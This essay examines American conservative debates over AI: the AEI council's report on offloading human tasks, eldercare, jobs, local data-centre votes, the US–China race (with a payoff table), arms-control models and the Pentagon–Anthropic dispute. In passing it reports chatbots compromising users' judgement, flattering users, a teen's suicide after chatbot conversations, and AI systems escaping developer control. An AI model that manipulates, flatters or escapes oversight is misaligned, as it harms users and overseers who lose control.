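The White House did not adopt M. Anthony Mills's proposal for a presidential council on AI, so the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) created its own Council on AI Ethics, led by Mills. At the launch in February 2026, Mills said that the members came from secular, religious, liberal and conservative traditions and that he did not want to "forge artificial consensus" (Gervasini, 2026, *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity*). The 19 members include Yuval Levin, who directs AEI's work on society and the constitution, and Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke. The theologian Brian Boyd wrote the council's first report, with contributions from Bill Drexel and Matt Elmore. Boyd also works for the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

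In *Offloading Ourselves*, Boyd leaves regulation aside because he thinks people can't decide what to do about AI until they better understand who they are and who they hope to become. Americans will answer those questions differently, so he does not prescribe one vision of the good life or say how society as a whole should respond.

Boyd's main argument is that people become what they repeatedly do, even if each use of AI seems to do a busy person more good than harm. A pastor loses little by letting a chatbot write one sermon in a hard week, but if he does it every week, he stops reflecting on the congregation and his own experience and becomes a worse pastor. Boyd gives the example of the poet Meghan O'Rourke, who has a chronic illness. ChatGPT at first gave her back some control over her life by handling tasks she had no energy for, but as she relied on it more, she came to feel that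 a ghost had colonised her brain.

Boyd also cites a study in which Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In one of every few thousand, the researchers saw a potential for "severe disempowerment", meaning that the AI might shape a user's beliefs or actions enough to compromise their judgement. They found milder cases in about one conversation in 60. Severe cases are rare, but millions of people use these systems. A study of separate conversations also can't show how years of use affect someone's habits.

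Boyd doesn't oppose AI in general. He contrasts two people whose lives algorithms have changed. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame, uses AI to describe her surroundings and to write maths problems in a form her screen reader can read. She says it has given her independence. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner in Louisiana, lost his chance at a parole hearing because a risk score had become the only test of who got one. Nothing he did in prison could change the score. The scoring system was much simpler than a modern AI model, but Boyd expects AI to make such decisions more common.

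To tell good uses from bad ones, he starts with people's unease, following Leon Kass, who appealed to the "wisdom of repugnance" in arguing against cloning. He admits that such feelings raise questions more than they prove anything. He also expects the unease to fade as people get used to AI, whether or not it was justified, which would make it an unreliable warning.

The council leaves policy aside, so it can include people who disagree about regulation, but someone could accept nearly all of its report and still favour either acceleration or a ban. The council is less neutral about the aims of AI's builders. Boyd rejects the hope of merging humans with machines, which he attributes to Sam Altman. He also objects that some leading builders openly want a superior intelligence to replace humanity.

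### Who looks after the old

In the 1970s MacIntyre complained of a "plastic flowers syndrome", in which a large hospital standardises its treatment of patients and then puts the same artificial bouquet in every room to imitate a personal touch. Boyd thinks AI makes the imitation much more convincing. In one study he cites, evaluators rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of physicians' answers. The physicians were answering strangers on an internet forum, so the study is weak evidence about doctors at a bedside, but it suggests that people can find a machine's attention more satisfying than a hurried person's.

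Nancy Berlinger, who studies ageing and commented on a draft of Boyd's report, responded in The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, speaking for herself and not the Center. She called the report thought-provoking and useful, and she shares the worry that habitually talking to tireless machines may make us impatient with one another and with the demands of care. But she also appreciates that a person designed an AI to demonstrate empathy, which people and institutions often fail to show, and she is curious whether a social robot could be a good-enough caregiver.

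Robert Nisbet, an American sociologist, gave a political reason to care who does this work. In *The Quest for Community* (1953), he argued that families, churches and local associations keep people's loyalty because they do things their members need, and that affection alone won't hold them together for long. As the modern state took over many of their tasks, they lost authority, and isolated people turned to the state for a sense of belonging as well. He thought these groups, when strong, limit the state because their members have other authorities to respect and other places to go for help.

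Suppose a daughter visits her father three times a week to cook, sort his pills and keep him company, and her brother and some people from church cover the other days. If a robot did all of this, they might still visit out of love, but nobody would have to organise a rota or ask a favour. If a public programme paid for the robot, the father would depend on a government and a company instead of his family and church, which also violates subsidiarity.

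However, many old people have no children nearby, and families in rich countries already leave much of this care to paid staff. A machine that lifts a patient or monitors him at night might let an exhausted family keep a father at home instead of moving him to an institution. Nisbet's argument supports using such a machine, because it helps the family do its job. Boyd leaves open the hardest case, an isolated person with Alzheimer's whose only company would be a chatbot. The chatbot takes no task away from an absent family, but it could make it easier for relatives to stay away.

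Research on AI companions doesn't settle the matter. Boyd reports preliminary findings that they raised users' self-esteem, especially among users who thought the chatbot was conscious. He also cites a study in which people seeking advice about their relationships preferred flattering AI answers to human advice and trusted them more. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

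### Paid work

Michael Sandel argues that putting a price on something can change its character. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), he describes how more parents came late to some Israeli day-care centres after the centres began to fine them for it, because they now treated lateness as a service they could buy. *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) argues that people want to contribute something others need and to be respected for it, so a government that makes up for lost jobs with cheaper goods or cash treats them only as consumers, when they are also producers.

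On this reasoning, AI could change how employers see their workers even before it replaces them. An employer who can price an AI system for every task in an office may start to see a bookkeeper as a set of tasks to buy from the cheapest supplier, not as a colleague the firm owes something. If the bookkeeper then loses the job and the government replaces the lost pay, the household has the same income, but nobody needs the bookkeeper's work. Some people would accept that and spend the time on their children or their town, which a communitarian should welcome. But they might not be respected for it, since Americans tend to respect paid work more than unpaid care.

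The best-known recent figure on lost work comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported in November that the researchers had projected white-collar employment from its growth between 2005 and 2019. On that trend there would have been about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the fall came mostly from employers stopping hiring rather than dismissing people.

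AI is only a possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic. The size of the gap depends heavily on the chosen trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, had earlier put the shortfall at about 3 million, using growth from 2015 to 2019 and his own group of white-collar industries. Employment in these industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Employers can't have reorganised their offices around ChatGPT by then, so something else probably started the decline. Output in the same industries kept growing while employment fell, as would be expected if AI later made workers more productive, but other improvements would have the same effect.

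Young workers may be losing the most. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. A Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers was more encouraging. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13% said it fell, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Both findings can be true, since the survey percentages don't show how many people each firm hired.

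The Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that entry-level jobs get work done and train newcomers. If employers stop needing the work, they also stop paying for the training, and beginners lose their route into the practice. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to protect full employment instead of relying on cash payments, and would use the revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. This comes close to what Sandel's argument requires, though Nisbet would ask how many of those jobs were with the state.

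### Building the models but limiting their spread

If the harm to schools and families comes from the spread of AI, a conservative might let companies keep developing better models and restrict where people use them. *The Right Needs AI Realism*, published in The American Conservative, comes close to this position. It argues that America should keep building because a retreat would leave the future to rivals, but that accountable people, not automated systems, should decide matters of law, liberty and livelihood. It also argues that government agencies should keep the ability to replace any company's model.

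Limits on the diffusion of AI are easiest to defend when they protect children. Schools that collect phones in the morning restrict their use without asking anyone to stop making them. Boyd sees an emerging consensus that children should not have AI companions, partly because of cases like that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot. His mother sued Character AI, the company behind the chatbot, and settled before trial. Several child-safety bills also restrict particular uses of AI but not its development.

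Limiting diffusion among adults is much harder. Keeping chatbots out of primary schools does not protect a bookkeeper's job, and a law that protected office work would have to stop businesses from buying what AI companies most want to sell. Those sales help pay for the next model. If a country seriously restricted them, the government might have to fund frontier development itself, and the most powerful AI systems would then belong to the state, whose power Nisbet wanted to limit. Conti rejects the compromise because he wants limits on development as well as diffusion.

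The Amish limit the spread of technology without a national law. Each local church district has an *Ordnung*, a set of rules for living that members affirm before communion, and members ask whether a new device would support or undermine that way of life. They have asked this about roller skates, engines, compressed air and power tools, and districts reach different answers. Many Amish refused home telephones because calls would interrupt the family and replace visits, but later let neighbours share one in a shed outside. They could keep most of the telephone's benefit because they had first decided what they wanted to protect.

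Boyd had recommended something similar two years before the council's report, in The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI*. He took the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, where it means the choices cultures make about which technologies to adopt. Boyd thinks every culture makes such choices, usually without noticing. He proposes that congregations, school boards and groups of friends first decide what they want for their children, and then choose or refuse particular kinds of AI. He points out that parents find it easier to refuse a child a phone when the child's friends don't have one either.

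Conti gives the main reason to doubt that this can work, using the legal scholar David Grewal's idea of "network power". Once enough people adopt a tool or standard, life without it becomes so inconvenient that the alternatives disappear, even if most people would have preferred one of them. Fifteen years ago, only a third of American mobile-phone owners had a smartphone. Now many employers and universities require one to log in, although Congress never required anyone to buy one. Conti expects the same of AI, and thinks that either everyone will effectively have to use it or nobody will.

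Whether a community can limit a technology on its own depends on how large the network is. A child wants a phone mainly because of a few dozen schoolmates, so the people at one school can solve the problem by acting together. An accountant competes with every firm in the country, and a town can't stop one who refuses to use AI from losing clients to faster firms elsewhere. An army has to think about foreign armies. Boyd's proposal therefore suits childhood, worship and friendship fairly well, suits paid work badly, and can't do much about war. He would like a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but that needs governments.

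The Amish escape some of this pressure because they have separated themselves from much of the network, to a degree that few Americans who worry about AI would choose. They join the church as adults and accept its discipline, and many work on farms or in small workshops among their own people. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents in Wisconsin take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

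Boyd knows that most people don't belong to such a cohesive group. He doubts that even a public school superintendent, who has so many constituencies to satisfy, can have a coherent idea of what education is for. He wants people to rebuild local communities, which they have other reasons to do, and to use American federalism so that people in different places can live differently. He also suggests separate AI models for different moral traditions, such as an Orthodox Jewish model and a classical liberal one, and chatbots that decline to answer certain moral questions without first establishing which tradition the user belongs to.

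This would give a religious school better choices than a single corporate chatbot, but the school would still depend on whoever builds the underlying models. Boyd quotes MacIntyre's remark that power belongs to those who determine the alternatives from which other people choose. Frontier companies still determine those alternatives for AI models, so local choice about how AI is adopted is valuable to a communitarian but doesn't amount to consent to its development.

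### Local consent to data centres

Towns have some direct power over AI development, because frontier models need buildings, electricity and water. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They backed restrictions or bans in all but one contest (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, and four others, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Citizens had started more than half of the measures, and 77% of voters rejected data centre development.

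Towns usually hold such votes where opponents have already organised, so the 77% can't be generalised to the whole country. But only 11% of Americans would support an AI data centre in their own community, according to a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll reported in *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026). Opposition came from both Republican and Democratic cities. Some of the measures only advised local officials or required a public vote before construction, rather than banning data centres.

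Most of the complaints were about electricity bills, water, noise, pollution and the loss of farmland, so the results don't show that these voters oppose AI. Data centres can bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue, and a town could reasonably accept one to pay for its school. Local consent isn't only a conservative cause, since Black-led groups in Memphis had already challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight.

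Communitarians have long supported local vetoes over building projects, and these votes are a fair example. But local vetoes are a clumsy way to govern frontier AI. A company that loses in one town can build in another, and the first town's schools and employers will use the resulting models anyway. If enough towns refused over water and noise, AI development would slow without anyone having voted on its pace. Pethokoukis could add that such vetoes are one reason Americans struggle to build houses and power stations.

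Large projects also raise the question of which level of government should decide. The proposed Stratos development in Box Elder County, Utah, would put data centres and energy plants on about 40,000 acres. Its critics have questioned the state's review, the oversight of water and who has the final say. A conservative who defends local control of schools would need a good reason to let the state overrule the county on Stratos.

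## Does loyalty to the nation mean winning the AI race?

In September 2026 President Trump told opponents of AI and data centres that only China was happy about their campaign, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). National conservatives have more reason than most people to take this argument seriously, because the nation is what they most want to protect. But to them a nation is both a people, with its own religion, families and ways of earning a living, and a power that has to hold its own against rivals. Building frontier AI quickly might strengthen the nation against its rivals while harming its people.

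### A people and a power

Chamberlain and colleagues included both ideas in their 2022 statement of principles without ranking them. They want each nation to follow its own constitutional, linguistic and religious inheritance, and they give the highest priority to conditions that help people marry, raise children and keep up a congregation. They also endorse rearmament and alliances that deter aggressors. They want governments to "aggressively pursue economic independence from hostile powers" and to support the industries that national defence depends on.

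Protecting a nation's way of life and building its strength usually support each other. A conquered people can't choose its own laws or schools, so anyone who wants to protect a nation's way of life has a reason to want a strong army. The two goals conflict when the source of strength would change that way of life, as frontier AI might by replacing the wages families live on.

Chamberlain and colleagues also criticise transnational corporations that show little loyalty to any country and promote "obsessive, destructive personal habits". They condemn crony capitalism, the use of state power to raise the profits of favoured firms. A national conservative who backs AI companies for the nation's sake therefore has to explain why these companies are loyal to it and why government help for them isn't cronyism.

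### The 2025 conference

The movement argued about this at its conference in Washington in September 2025. Nguyen reports in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half of the panels were explicitly about technology and that almost all the speakers were suspicious of the industry.

Senator Josh Hawley attacked transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, on national as much as religious grounds. He said that the republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, and that transhumanists want to replace what is common, "which means replacing common people", as Adams reported in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (2025). According to extracts in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025), AI would also entrench the world's most powerful people and put millions of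 Americans out of work. UnHerd (2025) quoted him warning of "a new kind of caste system".

A writer in The American Conservative replied that transhumanism is "a fringe notion" and that treating it as conservatism's main enemy is silly. That is partly fair, since an engineer can train a frontier model without being a transhumanist. But the caste system Hawley fears doesn't depend on anyone's ideology, because ordinary people would lose bargaining power if a few firms owned machines that did most of the country's work.

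Hawley's proposals in the extracts are much narrower than the problem he describes. He asked for strict technical standards to protect minors and for serious thought about age checks on chatbots. These measures would limit children's use of AI, but they would not stop a company from automating an accountant's job.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, went further and demanded an immediate worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). He put the risk of human extinction well above 50%, but he spent most of the talk on what would happen if everyone survived, because he had noticed that many listeners find extinction too speculative. He expected superintelligence to ruin education, work, marriage and religion. Husbands would stop being breadwinners,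 and every family would depend on welfare funded by AI companies, which might one day stop paying.

Later that day, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, argued in a speech that the founders of technology companies were as heroic as America's Founding Fathers. Miller then took the microphone. Nguyen reports that he told Sankar the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism" and was full of secular globalists who wanted mass unemployment. Sankar granted that many people in Silicon Valley had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in artificial general intelligence, but he denied that AI had to lead to a transhumanist future. He called AI "a uniquely American phenomenon" that could promote American values, and a tool for people willing to work hard.

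Miller's complaint about the builders' beliefs is more relevant to AI than to most products, because developers train their models to respond to moral questions. Christians can safely use a bridge designed by atheists, but an AI tutor, Miller's example, could teach millions of children the values of the company that built it. Boyd's proposal of separate models for different moral traditions would only partly prevent this.

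Sankar's answer works for software that a hospital or an army uses for a task it has chosen, but not for superintelligence, which several companies say they are trying to build. A machine's country of origin doesn't determine what it will do. Miller argued that a superintelligent machine would take Americans' jobs but would not be American in any meaningful sense, since it would not marry, worship or share the country's traditions.

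The conference also showed that someone can fear both China and American AI companies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, called for a "hard decouple" from China, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). In his closing remarks, he called AI a "bottomless pit" and said he didn't want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, making decisions for Americans. Michael Toscano, who directs a technology project for families, objected that "beat China" was a barren goal if it required parents to give up a happier future for their children.

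Toscano wanted the administration to set up places in government where technologists and defenders of the family could negotiate. Brad Littlejohn described this proposal in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* and noted that on the day Hawley spoke, two dozen technology leaders had dinner with the president a few blocks away. Negotiation could produce a workable compromise, but only if both sides take part.

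### What does Silicon Valley owe the country?

*The Technological Republic*, by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska, makes the most developed argument for using AI to serve the nation. Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book in April 2026, and the post drew 32 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

*The Technological Republic, in brief*, by Karp and Zamiska, begins by arguing that Silicon Valley's engineers are obliged to help defend the United States because the country made the Valley's rise possible. Karp and Zamiska argue that free societies can't survive on moral appeals alone and need hard power, which in this century "will be built on software". They expect deterrence based on AI to replace nuclear deterrence. They also think someone will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, because the country's adversaries won't pause for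 "theatrical debates" about whether to develop them.

Karp and Zamiska's argument fits national conservatism much better than an appeal to growth does, because they treat a company as a member of a community, with duties it didn't choose. They suggest considering universal national service so that everyone shares the risk of the next war, and they object to the "hollow pluralism" of asking people to join a nation without saying what it is. DW reports that critics called a summary of their argument evidence of "techno-fascism". Karp's company, Palantir, sells software to governments, so it profits when others accept this account of their duty.

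The debt gives an engineer a reason to build missile defences or software that protects a power grid, but neither requires superintelligence. If the debt is to the American people, they should also have some say in how companies repay it. A firm that equips the army has helped the nation as a military power, but it may have harmed the nation's people if it also put half a town out of work.

Karp and Zamiska's case for speed depends mostly on their prediction that adversaries "will proceed." If rivals will build the weapons whatever America does, American restraint can't stop them. But governments have sometimes stopped making weapons when they could check that the other side had stopped too.

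### Vance between two tribes

Vice President JD Vance has tried to show that nobody has to choose between the two ideas of the nation. In Paris in February 2025, he told foreign leaders that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) interpreted his speech as putting innovation above regulation and international accords. The next month, in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) called himself "a proud member of both tribes", the populists and the techno-optimists.

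His argument in the second speech has three parts. First, he said that invention usually raises the value of labour. People once feared that cash machines would replace bank tellers, but finance now employs more people in customer service, and they earn more. Second, he said that workers and inventors have a common enemy in globalisation, which moved factories abroad and let firms rely on cheap labour when they should have been inventing things. Third, he warned that America's decline as a manufacturer had left it exposed. It built three Liberty ships every two days during the Second World War but now builds about five commercial ships a year, and one Chinese state firm built more in 2024 than America has since the war. He said that such a rival would not pass up AI.

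The comparison with cash machines and the warning about China rest on conflicting assumptions about AI. A cash machine took over one part of a teller's job and left the rest. If AI is like that, workers have little to fear, but falling behind China would be more like losing a market than losing a war. If AI is powerful enough to decide which country dominates the century, a cash machine is a poor guide to what will happen to workers. Miller also answered the comparison by arguing that AI able to learn any job would take the new jobs too.

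Vance came close to admitting this in the same speech. He recalled a dinner in about 2016 where he worried that people who lost their jobs would lose something dignified, even if they kept their incomes. A technology executive suggested that "digital, fully immersive gaming" could give them a purpose, and Vance's wife texted him that they had to leave. He also quoted John Paul II and said that technology should enhance the value of labour, not supplant it. That is a clear standard, but he didn't say what the government should do about AI that fails to meet it.

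Farrell thinks the two factions want such different futures that moving towards one means moving away from the other. This claim is too strong if Vance is right about cash machines, because better tools could then both raise wages and strengthen the army. The claim is much more plausible when applied to companies that want to automate nearly everything.

In September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace, Vance rejected the idea. He called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", as Sunil reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). He told companies that believed they were building Frankenstein's monster to stop building it, according to Andersen's *Bygger ni Frankenstein* (2026).

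Vance's suspicion is reasonable, because a large company may want licensing rules that a small competitor can't afford to meet. His advice to stop is harder to reconcile with his other views. A company that stops alone loses to those that carry on, which is why employees of the AI companies had asked for government help. If every leading American company followed his advice, the country would stop without any assurance that China would too. Vance rejects that outcome as a policy, yet he would leave the decision to a few executives.

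### Algorithmic immigrants

On 9 September 2026, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, defended AI against Joe Allen, an ally of Bannon, in a similar debate on the right. It took place in Dallas, across town from the Republican convention where Trump was about to speak. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’* gives the fullest account.

Allen called a data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and said these immigrants would take Americans' jobs and watch them at work. He openly drew on hostility to Muslim immigration, comparing a data centre to a mosque whose members want a different future from their neighbours. Lonsdale said that he was "obsessed with civil liberties" and that opposition to AI and surveillance was partly a "psyop from the left", which was a weak reply to Allen, who comes from Bannon's circle. Smith (2026) concluded in *AI loses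 a Dallas debate* that the case for AI lost. Gizmodo's reporter, who was not there, judged from the applause that the crowd moved towards Allen. One hard-right audience is poor evidence about Republicans in general, but national conservatives need to persuade audiences like this one.

Miller had used the same comparison a year earlier, when he accused the administration of guarding the country's geographical borders while neglecting its "digital borders". Chamberlain and colleagues grant that immigration has made immense contributions to Western nations, but want much tighter limits, and in some cases a moratorium, until governments find a better policy. A national conservative who accepts the comparison could likewise grant that AI brings benefits and still support a temporary halt.

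Comparing AI models to immigrants is misleading. An immigrant is a person, made in God's image according to the same 2022 statement, who can marry, learn the language and become a citizen, while an AI model is a product with an owner. Allen thought that talking about AI as if it were human might lead to more accountability, because a person who urged a child to commit suicide would face charges. But the company is the party to charge, and calling its product an immigrant makes the company easier to overlook. Most of the systems Allen complained about also come from American firms on American soil, so restricting them would take ordinary domestic law rather than border controls.

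Allen made a better point about the White House's pictures of Trump with robots. He said that people who see robot soldiers facing Iran or Russia reasonably imagine that the robots "will not always be pointed outward".

### The China argument in numbers

According to an essay in UnHerd, Senator Ted Cruz said on his podcast that if the world must have killer robots, he would prefer American ones to Chinese ones. This argument for racing is convincing if killer robots will be built anyway.

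Suppose America and China each decide whether to race or hold back, and neither knows the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for America. China's numbers are the same with the positions reversed.

| Assumption | Both hold back | America races alone | Both race | America holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is the best outcome | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
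| Mutual restraint is the best outcome | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Each country that races costs both sides 5 | 3 | −1 | −9 | −5 |

If winning is the best outcome for America, it should race whether or not China does. Racing gives America a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and most people who say America has no alternative to racing seem to have something like it in mind.

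In the second row, the winner still gains an advantage but would have been better off if nobody had raced. America should therefore hold back if it expects China to do the same, and race otherwise. With these numbers, holding back is better if the chance that China will hold back is above 50%. (If that chance is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.) Inspections would be valuable here because they could raise *p*.

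The third row adds to the first row a danger that crosses borders, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Each country that races lowers each side's result by 5, so if both race, each side's result falls by 10. America should now hold back whatever China does, because it gets 3 instead of −1 if China holds back, and −5 instead of −9 if China races.

The third row doesn't require a very large danger. In the first row, racing always gains a country exactly 1, so holding back is better once each racer lowers both sides' payoffs by more than 1. If the disaster would lower them by 100, each racer has to add only slightly more than one percentage point to its probability. Two people who agree completely about China's intentions can therefore disagree about whether to race if one thinks the risk is 0.5% and the other thinks it is 5%. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which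 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Supporters of the race have a good reply to the third row, where a second racer adds as much danger as the first. If China is going to build superintelligence anyway, a more careful American company might get there first and make everyone safer. Suppose a second racer adds no danger, so the danger still subtracts 5. If China races, America gets −4 by racing and −5 by holding back, so it should race. If China holds back, America gets 3 by holding back and −1 by racing. Holding back is therefore better overall if the chance that China will hold back too is more than 20%. So this reply justifies racing only if China is very likely to race, or if American companies are so much more careful that their entry reduces the danger.

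Miller rejected the picture of a race up a mountain and said that both countries were "racing off a cliff". He thought they could easily stop once they saw this, because secretly building superintelligence would be suicide. He is right if both governments believe that. But if America believes it and China still expects to gain from racing, China will continue. In the third row, America should still hold back, but it would end up with −5 because of a danger it did nothing to create, which few nationalists would willingly accept.

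A nationalist could also reject the first row for reasons other than extinction. Scoring a win as 4 assumes that whatever makes the nation more powerful is good for it. If Hawley is right that unchecked AI would create a caste system, America could win and still be worse off than if both countries had held back, as in the second row. A nationalist who fears only for wages and families therefore has a reason to want an agreement with China, but would still race without one. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be worse for American families than any economic change might stay in the first row.

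The model treats racing as a single choice, but a country can pursue some parts of it without others. The UnHerd essay distinguishes hawks who want to accelerate America from hawks who want to obstruct China by denying it chips, model files and training methods. It observes that the more officials fear AI itself, the more they tend to favour obstruction over acceleration. Bannon's call for decoupling is a form of obstruction, while the investors who want to sell China advanced chips support acceleration without obstruction.

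Threats can change the payoffs too. The essay describes a proposal borrowed from nuclear deterrence, in which America would publicly set a limit, such as the size of a training run, and threaten sanctions or cyberattacks if China passed it. Suppose each country could lower the other's payoff from racing alone by 2. In the first row, that payoff would fall to 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. But a country that carried out such a threat might start a war, which the populist right also wants to avoid.

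### Agreement without a world government

America would need an agreement it could verify to slow AI development without falling behind its rivals. Verification suggests an international inspectorate, which is a problem for national conservatives because they distrust international bodies. Andersen reported that in September António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for common standards and stronger global cooperation on AI. Many national conservatives would oppose anything the UN ran.

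The principles of Chamberlain and colleagues allow more international cooperation than their rhetoric suggests. They accept alliances, trade agreements and other joint work between countries, as long as each member stays independent. They object when elected governments transfer authority to bodies above them. Whether an AI treaty would do that depends on how governments design it, and arms control treaties offer several models.

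The treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 fits national conservatism best. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. Each country inspected the other's bases, so no international agency had authority over either. Either side could leave with six months' notice, and the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

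The 1972 convention banning biological weapons shows the risk of a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. The later ban on chemical weapons has a permanent international inspectorate in The Hague. Twenty-six US senators, all Republicans, voted against ratifying that ban in 1997. Yet the inspectorate can't write laws for member countries, and each government punishes violators in its own courts. A national conservative might prefer Reagan's arrangement but would struggle to argue that the inspectorate in The Hague ends self-government.

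AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but anyone with the right access can copy a model file, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a harmless chatbot. Inspectors would have to watch large data centres and the chips in them. Each country would worry about espionage, because inspectors might also learn how it trains its models. Cheating could also bring an advantage sooner, since a country needs years to build a missile arsenal, but a company close to superintelligence might need only months to reach it.

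The right to withdraw reassures nationalists that their country remains free, but it also makes each side less confident that the other will stay. In the second row of the table, whether holding back makes sense depends on that confidence. Six months' notice may be reasonable for missiles but far too short for AI.

A national conservative who objects to international bodies because they weaken self-government has a similar reason to worry about sovereignty without an agreement. Voters can't remove the officials of an international agency, which is a good reason not to let the agency govern them, but they can't remove the head of OpenAI either, and nobody could remove an AI system that escaped human control.

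China's record gives only limited evidence about whether it would agree to anything. It already restricts exports of some AI technologies, but these controls do nothing to slow development inside China. They resemble what American hawks want to do to China, and one would expect them from a government that regards AI as a national asset and wants to win.

China signed the joint statement at the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, while the United States refused. But the statement set no binding limits and provided for no inspections, so it gives neither country much reason to expect restraint from the other.

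Direct talks between the two governments would fit national conservatism better than a statement signed by dozens of countries. The UnHerd essay urged Trump to seek a "Deal of the Century" with China, modelled on nuclear agreements, and pointed out that he had already made pragmatic engagement with Russia respectable among Republicans. Hashim and colleagues reported that Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang would attend a state dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026, after talks between senior officials. Both men's companies have a lot to gain or lose from any agreement, and a populist might ask who represented the people whose jobs were at risk.

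### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that wins the race, or agrees to stop it, also has to settle its relationship with the companies that build the systems. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is one example. The administration designated the company a supply-chain risk even while it explored using Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats, according to The American Conservative. The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product because of its views on safety. Anthropic said that it couldn't control its models once they were running in classified settings, and it ruled out their use for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

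Karp and Zamiska's principle favours the Pentagon. If a Marine asks for a better rifle, they write, "we should build it; and the same goes for software". They think that the country should debate whether to use force, and that engineers shouldn't settle the matter by refusing to supply the troops. One argument for this is democratic, since Americans can vote out a president who misuses the army but not Anthropic's board.

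But national conservatives also want a "strong but limited state, subject to constitutional restraints". Mass surveillance of Americans is the kind of power they feared when they thought progressives controlled the federal government. A company that refuses to help with it is protecting the people against that power, whatever its politics. A supplier can also refuse to sell something without claiming authority over the state, as a printer can turn down a government contract. The difficulty arises when only a few suppliers exist and the army has come to depend on one of them.

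The article in The American Conservative argues that private vendors should have no veto over the state, and that the state should not use its purchasing power to erase ethical and contractual limits. It proposes that the government be able to replace any company's model. This would help reduce dependence on any one company, because an agency with three suppliers can still use the other two if one refuses. It would do less to limit the agency, which could choose the supplier with the fewest objections. To limit the agency, Congress would have to write the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that they bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

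The dispute also makes the administration's approach to AI development look odd, because the Pentagon objects when a company decides how the military may use AI, while Vance leaves companies to decide whether what they are building is too dangerous to finish. A system that could overpower the country's defences is a matter of defence before anyone buys it, so one can't justify the difference by saying that defence belongs to the state and invention to private firms. A national conservative who wants elected officials to control how the military uses AI has the same reason to want them to decide whether a private company may build superintelligence.

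## What have American conservatives proposed and enacted?

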